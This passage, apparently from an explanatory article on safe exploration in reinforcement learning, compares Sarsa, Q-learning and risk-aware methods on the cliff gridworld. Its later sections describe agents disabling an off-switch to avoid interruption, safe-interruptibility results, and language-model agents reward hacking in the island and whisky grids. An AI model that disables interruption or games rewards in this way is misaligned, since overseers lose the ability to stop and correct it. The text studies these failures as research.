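Based on the paper's table, the new method had about 70% fewer failures than Sarsa and 65% fewer than Q-learning, though the paper's text gives 35% and 30%. Plain Sarsa did worse than Q-learning here and in two harder versions, the reverse of the textbook result.

This is useful evidence about learning with fewer falls, but it doesn't show a preference for safety over expected return, because the mean return rose as well. The traps always act the same way, so the mismatch U probably reflects estimates that are still changing rather than randomness in the environment.

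The scores from these experiments can't be compared with one another or with the textbook's −25 and −50. Even the basic rules differ:

| Version | Each step | Fall | Episode lasts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Textbook | −1 | −100 | until the goal |
| Naskar and colleagues | −1 | −30 | until the goal, at most 1,000 steps |
| Luo and Delage | −1 | −100 | until the goal or a fall |
| Marthe and colleagues | 0 | −0.5 | at most 15 steps |
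| Su and colleagues | 0 | −0.5 to −0.9 | no step limit |
| Shahrooei and Baheri | −1 | −49 | until the goal or a fall |

The risk parameters aren't comparable either. The effect of θ depends on the size of the rewards, so θ = 10 means far more caution when the penalty is 30 points than when it is half a point.

### What risk-adjusted values leave out

García and Fernández object to methods that build risk aversion into the action values, because conservative updates can make the policy too pessimistic and the adjusted values no longer show an action's true long-run return. In the two-path example, CVaR gives the edge path a value of −34.4. That number alone doesn't show that the path's average return is −14.1, or that it beats the detour in 99% of crossings.

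The first problem depends partly on the size of θ. With a moderate θ, Marthe and colleagues' agent reached the goal safely, but with a θ twice as large, it made no attempt to. A suitable value is hard to choose in advance because it depends on the rewards and on how slippery the grid is.

Two of the methods above address the second problem. Shahrooei and Baheri subtract the risk term only when the agent chooses an action. The ordinary Sarsa rule still updates the table, so its entries still estimate the expected return of the more cautious policy that the agent follows. Marthe and colleagues use exponential utility only to produce a list of candidate policies, then score each candidate directly on an interpretable measure, such as the probability of a fall. The choice of policy then doesn't depend on the adjusted values, but this approach requires the slip probabilities, which an agent learning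 by trial and error doesn't know.

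## Does the example show how to explore safely?

The example only partly shows how to explore safely. Like Q-learning, Sarsa learns to avoid the cliff by falling off it, and the usual account of the example leaves out those early falls.

If the table starts at zero, as in Weatherwax's program, every move the agent tries ends up with a negative entry, so an untried move looks best. On any square it visits a few times, the agent therefore tries all four moves, including any that leads into the cliff. Eleven moves on the grid do: down from each of the ten squares above the cliff, and right from the start. Each has its own entry, so the agent learns nothing about stepping down from column 6 by falling from column 5. One fall may not be enough to keep it from repeating the same move. With α = 0.1, a fall lowers the entry from 0 to somewhere between −10 and −12. The total reward for a safe crossing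 from the squares nearest the start is about as low, so stepping down can soon look like the best move again.

Sarsa also keeps falling after it has learned the detour. The start is next to the cliff, and at ε = 0.1 the agent has a 2.5% chance of stepping right into it from there. Over 500 episodes, that adds up to about a dozen falls, compared with more than 100 for Q-learning on the edge path. Neither method is suitable when even one fall is unacceptable.

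### Changing the exploration

García and Fernández include both the learning period and later use in safe reinforcement learning. On the textbook grid, only the learning period is a problem, because neither agent falls once it stops exploring. Their survey separates methods that change what the agent optimizes, such as the risk-averse objectives above, from methods that keep the objective and change how the agent explores. Sarsa does neither, because its objective is risk-neutral and its exploratory moves are as random as Q-learning's.

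They also point out that most algorithms start with no outside knowledge and improve only after gathering enough information through random exploration, which can lead the agent into harmful states. In the cliff-walking gridworld, the agent can't tell a cliff square from any other until it enters one and loses 100 points, so a learner without outside knowledge has to fall at least once to discover the danger.

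The simplest way to use outside knowledge is to start with a better table. Someone who knows the map could set the eleven dangerous entries to −113 before the first episode. García and Fernández cite gridworld experiments in which well-chosen starting values drastically reduced collisions with obstacles. With ε-greedy exploration, though, this would only prevent falls on greedy moves. Random moves don't depend on the table, so an agent on the edge would still randomly step off as often as before. To prevent that, the designer must also remove the eleven moves from the random choice. Sarsa would then learn the edge path even at ε = 0.1, because exploring there would no longer be dangerous.

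Starting knowledge can also have gaps. Suppose the agent learns from a recording of someone walking along the top path. The recording contains no falls and no visits to the edge, so the agent can't learn about the cliff from it. If the agent leaves the recorded route to look for a shorter one, it is again exploring without knowing about the danger.

A teacher can fill such gaps during learning if the agent asks for help at the right time. In one method that García and Fernández describe, the agent asks when its highest and lowest action values in a state are close together. This works well at first, when the table is all zeros and the agent asks everywhere. But in the upper rows, the best and worst moves differ by only about two points even when the values are correct, so the agent would keep asking where mistakes are harmless. In their own earlier method, the agent asks when a state is too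 unlike the ones it knows. They concede that this may be too late, which is a problem here because an agent that knows only the middle path is already two steps from a fall.

Alternatively, the teacher could watch every move and replace any step into the cliff with a safe one. This prevents falls, but the agent may not learn to avoid the cliff. If it updates only the entry for the teacher's move, the entry for stepping down never changes. In a table that started at zero, that entry remains the highest for the square, so the agent will step off the cliff as soon as the teacher leaves. The teacher therefore also has to mark the blocked move as bad, for instance by supplying the penalty for falling.

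### Exploring by risk

Law (2005), in *Risk-Directed Exploration in Reinforcement Learning*, a master's thesis at McGill University, makes the exploratory choice itself depend on danger. The risk of a move is

Risk(s, a) = λ H(s, a) − (1 − λ) E[R(s, a)] / max_b |E[R(s, b)]|.

H is the entropy of the move's outcome, a measure of how unpredictable it is. The other term compares the move's expected immediate reward with the largest one available in that state, ignoring signs, and λ sets the balance between the two. The agent then scores each move by

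U(s, a) = p (1 − Risk(s, a)) + (1 − p) Q(s, a)

and chooses it with a probability proportional to exp(U/τ), where τ is a "temperature" that controls how random the choice is. As in Shahrooei and Baheri's method, the risk term affects only the choice of move, not the table.

On an edge square, the outcome of every move is certain, so the entropy is zero. With λ = 0.5, stepping down has a risk of 0.5 and the other three moves have a risk of 0.005. When p = 0.6 and τ = 0.05, two settings that Law uses, and the table is still all zeros, the agent steps down about 0.09% of the time, compared with 25% if it ignored risk.

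This measure covers only the next step. On the middle path, all four moves lose one point and have the same risk, so nothing discourages the agent from moving down to the edge. Law's agent can walk beside the cliff and rarely step off, whereas a Sarsa agent keeps away from the edge.

Law's method requires a model of each move's likely outcomes and rewards. If the agent has to learn this model, it has no information about the 100-point penalty until its first fall. Law tested the method on two cliff worlds, with both given and learned models, and reports that it can perform better during learning than ordinary exploration with the same exponential rule. Law also notes that the safety term can raise the scores of bad moves, so the agent may choose them more often than it should.

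### Limiting the fall rate

Under a constraint, the agent maximizes its return while keeping some other quantity, such as the fall rate, within a limit. García and Fernández class this as a change of objective. If at most 5% of crossings may include a fall, the constraint rules out the edge path at ε = 0.1, where over 22% do, and allows the middle path, where about 3% do, counting falls from the start square. The designer doesn't have to decide how many points a fall is worth, and changing the penalty wouldn't change which paths are allowed. With a limit of 1%, no path would qualify at ε = 0.1, because the fall rate from the start square alone is higher than that. The agent would have to explore less on that square.

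But the agent must know its fall rate to obey the limit. To be 95% confident that a route's rate is below 1%, it needs about 300 crossings in a row without a fall, and if the route is dangerous, it finds out by falling. A constraint that holds from the first episode therefore needs outside information too.

All this assumes that the agent survives its falls. In the textbook task, a fall loses the agent only 100 points, the same number it would lose by taking 50 two-move detours. A robot that drives off a real cliff may have no next episode in which to use what it learned.

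*AI Safety Gridworlds* (Leike, Martic and colleagues, 2017) lists several definitions of safe exploration. One requires that the agent can very probably return to its starting state or another safe state. Even falling off the cliff in the textbook example satisfies this definition, because the fall takes the agent straight back to the start.

In their own test grid, Leike and colleagues end the episode if the agent enters the water. The agent has to cross an island to a goal worth 50 points, losing one point per step. It can observe its distance to the nearest water and is supposed to keep that distance above zero from the beginning. They trained two learners based on neural networks, the on-policy A2C and the off-policy Rainbow. Both learned to reach the goal, but only after entering the water more than 100 times. Neither had a way to use the distance reading, so they ignored it.

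### Whisky and the off switch

Sarsa and Q-learning differ in two other grids in the suite much as they do on the cliff. In both grids, something changes the agent's moves, but the desired response differs between the two.

In the whisky-and-gold grid, a flask of whisky worth 5 points lies on the direct route to gold worth 50. Drinking it raises the agent's exploration rate to 0.9, so most of its later moves are random. The route around the flask takes six moves and returns 44 points, according to *Discovering Agentic Safety Specifications from 1-Bit Danger Signals* (Gallego, 2026). The direct route is two moves shorter and would return 51 points if the agent made no random moves after drinking. Q-learning's target leaves out those random moves, while Sarsa's includes them, so Sarsa gives drinking a low value.

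In the off-switch grid, the agent must cross a square where it has a 50% chance of being interrupted. If interrupted, it stays there, losing a point per step, until the episode ends after 100 steps. The agent can disable the interruption by stepping on a button, which lengthens its route from 8 moves to 12. With the button, the agent gets 38 points. Without it, the agent gets 42 points half the time and about −100 otherwise, for an average of −29. An agent that maximizes reward should therefore press the button.

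The designers don't want the agent to plan around interruptions. The interruption represents people stopping a warehouse robot to prevent a collision, and the robot should neither seek nor avoid being stopped. An agent can sensibly plan around its own drunkenness, but planning around a supervisor's decisions defeats the purpose of supervision. Q-learning accounts for neither, which is a fault in the whisky grid but an advantage here.

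Laurent Orseau and Stuart Armstrong proved in 2016 that interruptions that temporarily replace an agent's policy affect what Sarsa learns but not what Q-learning learns. They also gave a modified version of Sarsa, called Safe Sarsa, that the interruptions don't affect. The experiments by Leike and colleagues fit this result. Rainbow, which uses a Q-learning update, drank the whisky and didn't press the button. With a Sarsa update, Rainbow avoided the whisky. A2C, the on-policy learner, pressed the button.

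The result depends on which move the agent records. Suppose the agent tries to go left and the interruption makes it push against a wall instead. If it records the push, Q-learning learns that pushing against a wall doesn't move the agent, and still values going left. If it records "left", going left seems to fail half the time, as it would if the agent slipped. Q-learning accounts for slips, so it would learn to avoid the interruption. Leike and colleagues had to change their code so that Rainbow recorded the move it actually made.

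### Which next action does the update use?

The difference depends on which next action the update uses. Leike and colleagues attributed it to on-policy versus off-policy learning, but Langlois and Everitt (2021) show in *How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified* that this isn't the right distinction.

Langlois and Everitt define two versions of Sarsa for cases where something can override the agent's choice of action. *Virtual Sarsa* draws the next action A′ in the update rule from the agent's own policy, even if a different action takes place, while *Empirical Sarsa* uses the action that takes place. Both are on-policy, since neither uses the highest-valued action unless the policy does.

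They tested both versions in slightly altered grids. They shrank the whisky grid to 4 × 2 squares. Purely random moves would have done little harm in so small a space, so they made the random moves after drinking tend to lead away from the goal.

| Method | Next action in the target | Drinks the whisky? | Presses the button? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Q-learning | the highest-valued one | yes | no |
| Virtual Sarsa | one drawn from the agent's policy | yes | no |
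| Empirical Sarsa | the one that takes place | no | yes |

Virtual Sarsa behaved like Q-learning even though it is on-policy. Langlois and Everitt prove that the two converge to the same values if virtual Sarsa's exploration fades to zero and it tries every action infinitely often in every state. In the off-switch grid, individual runs of virtual Sarsa still switched between strategies, probably because the step size was fixed.

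A detail in the earlier experiments supports their explanation. Leike and colleagues limited Rainbow to one-step targets because with three-step targets it quickly learned to avoid the whisky. A three-step target includes the rewards from moves the agent actually made, so the estimate partly reflects its random moves after drinking the whisky, even though the method is nominally off-policy.

In the textbook cliff example, nothing overrides the agent's choices, so virtual and empirical Sarsa are the same algorithm. But if we treat exploration as interference with a greedy policy, virtual Sarsa becomes Q-learning and empirical Sarsa becomes the textbook's Sarsa.

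None of the three methods behaves as desired in both grids. Langlois and Everitt explain that a designer can get the desired behavior in both by choosing which moves the agent records. If it records its intended moves after drinking, the whisky's effects look like slips, and Q-learning learns to avoid the flask. If it records the actual moves during interruptions, Q-learning ignores the interruptions.

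This doesn't solve the problem of the teacher at the cliff. The convergence proof requires the learner to try every action repeatedly, but a teacher who always blocks the step off the edge prevents the learner from ever taking it.

### Language models in the same grids

A language model has a great deal of outside knowledge even when it has never navigated a particular grid. Çağatan and Zhao (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents*, turned the suite into text and tested four models without training them on it: GPT-4.1-mini, GPT-5-mini and two versions of Qwen3-235B. The prompt showed the grid and listed the possible moves, but did not describe any goals or dangers.

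On the island, the models averaged between 43.7 and 46 points. An episode that ends in the water misses the 50-point reward, so such high averages with very little spread mean that the models almost never entered the water. They avoided the first fall, which a learner starting from a blank table can't do. The scores don't show whether they did this by reading the map sensibly or by recognizing a well-known public test.

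Training by trial and error produced the opposite behavior in smaller models. Çağatan and Zhao trained Qwen2.5 models with 1.5 to 14 billion parameters on the island grid. Those with up to 7 billion parameters learned to head for the water. They apparently failed to distinguish it from the goal, since both end the episode. The reward reinforced this behavior because a quick death loses only a few points, while wandering for 50 steps loses 50. The largest model learned to reach the goal in one training run, but not consistently across runs. On the textbook cliff, an agent can't limit its losses by falling, because it loses 100 points and returns to the start.

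The scores suggest that the whisky grid isn't nearly solved, although Çağatan and Zhao describe it that way too. GPT-5-mini averaged 47.9 points, and an agent that walks around the flask can get at most 44. If drinking and walking straight on returns 51, GPT-5-mini must have drunk in more than half of its episodes. The whisky also can't have impaired it much, probably because whisky in the original grid raises the agent's own exploration rate, which a language model doesn't have. Drinking would then add five points with no penalty, and the test wouldn't measure whether a model avoids impairing itself.

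Gallego's version did randomize 90% of the moves after drinking. The agents were Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash, and the prompt called the flask an "item" worth 5 points without mentioning its effect. Agents with a fixed prompt drank every time and averaged about 1 point, even when the prompt told them to reason step by step. Other agents could review each batch of three episodes and rewrite their instructions. After one review, they walked around the flask and scored 44 or very close to it. Some received a warning whenever they did something dangerous. Others saw only their rewards, which were enough in this grid. In the runs Gallego reports round by round, the agent drank in all three episodes before its first review.
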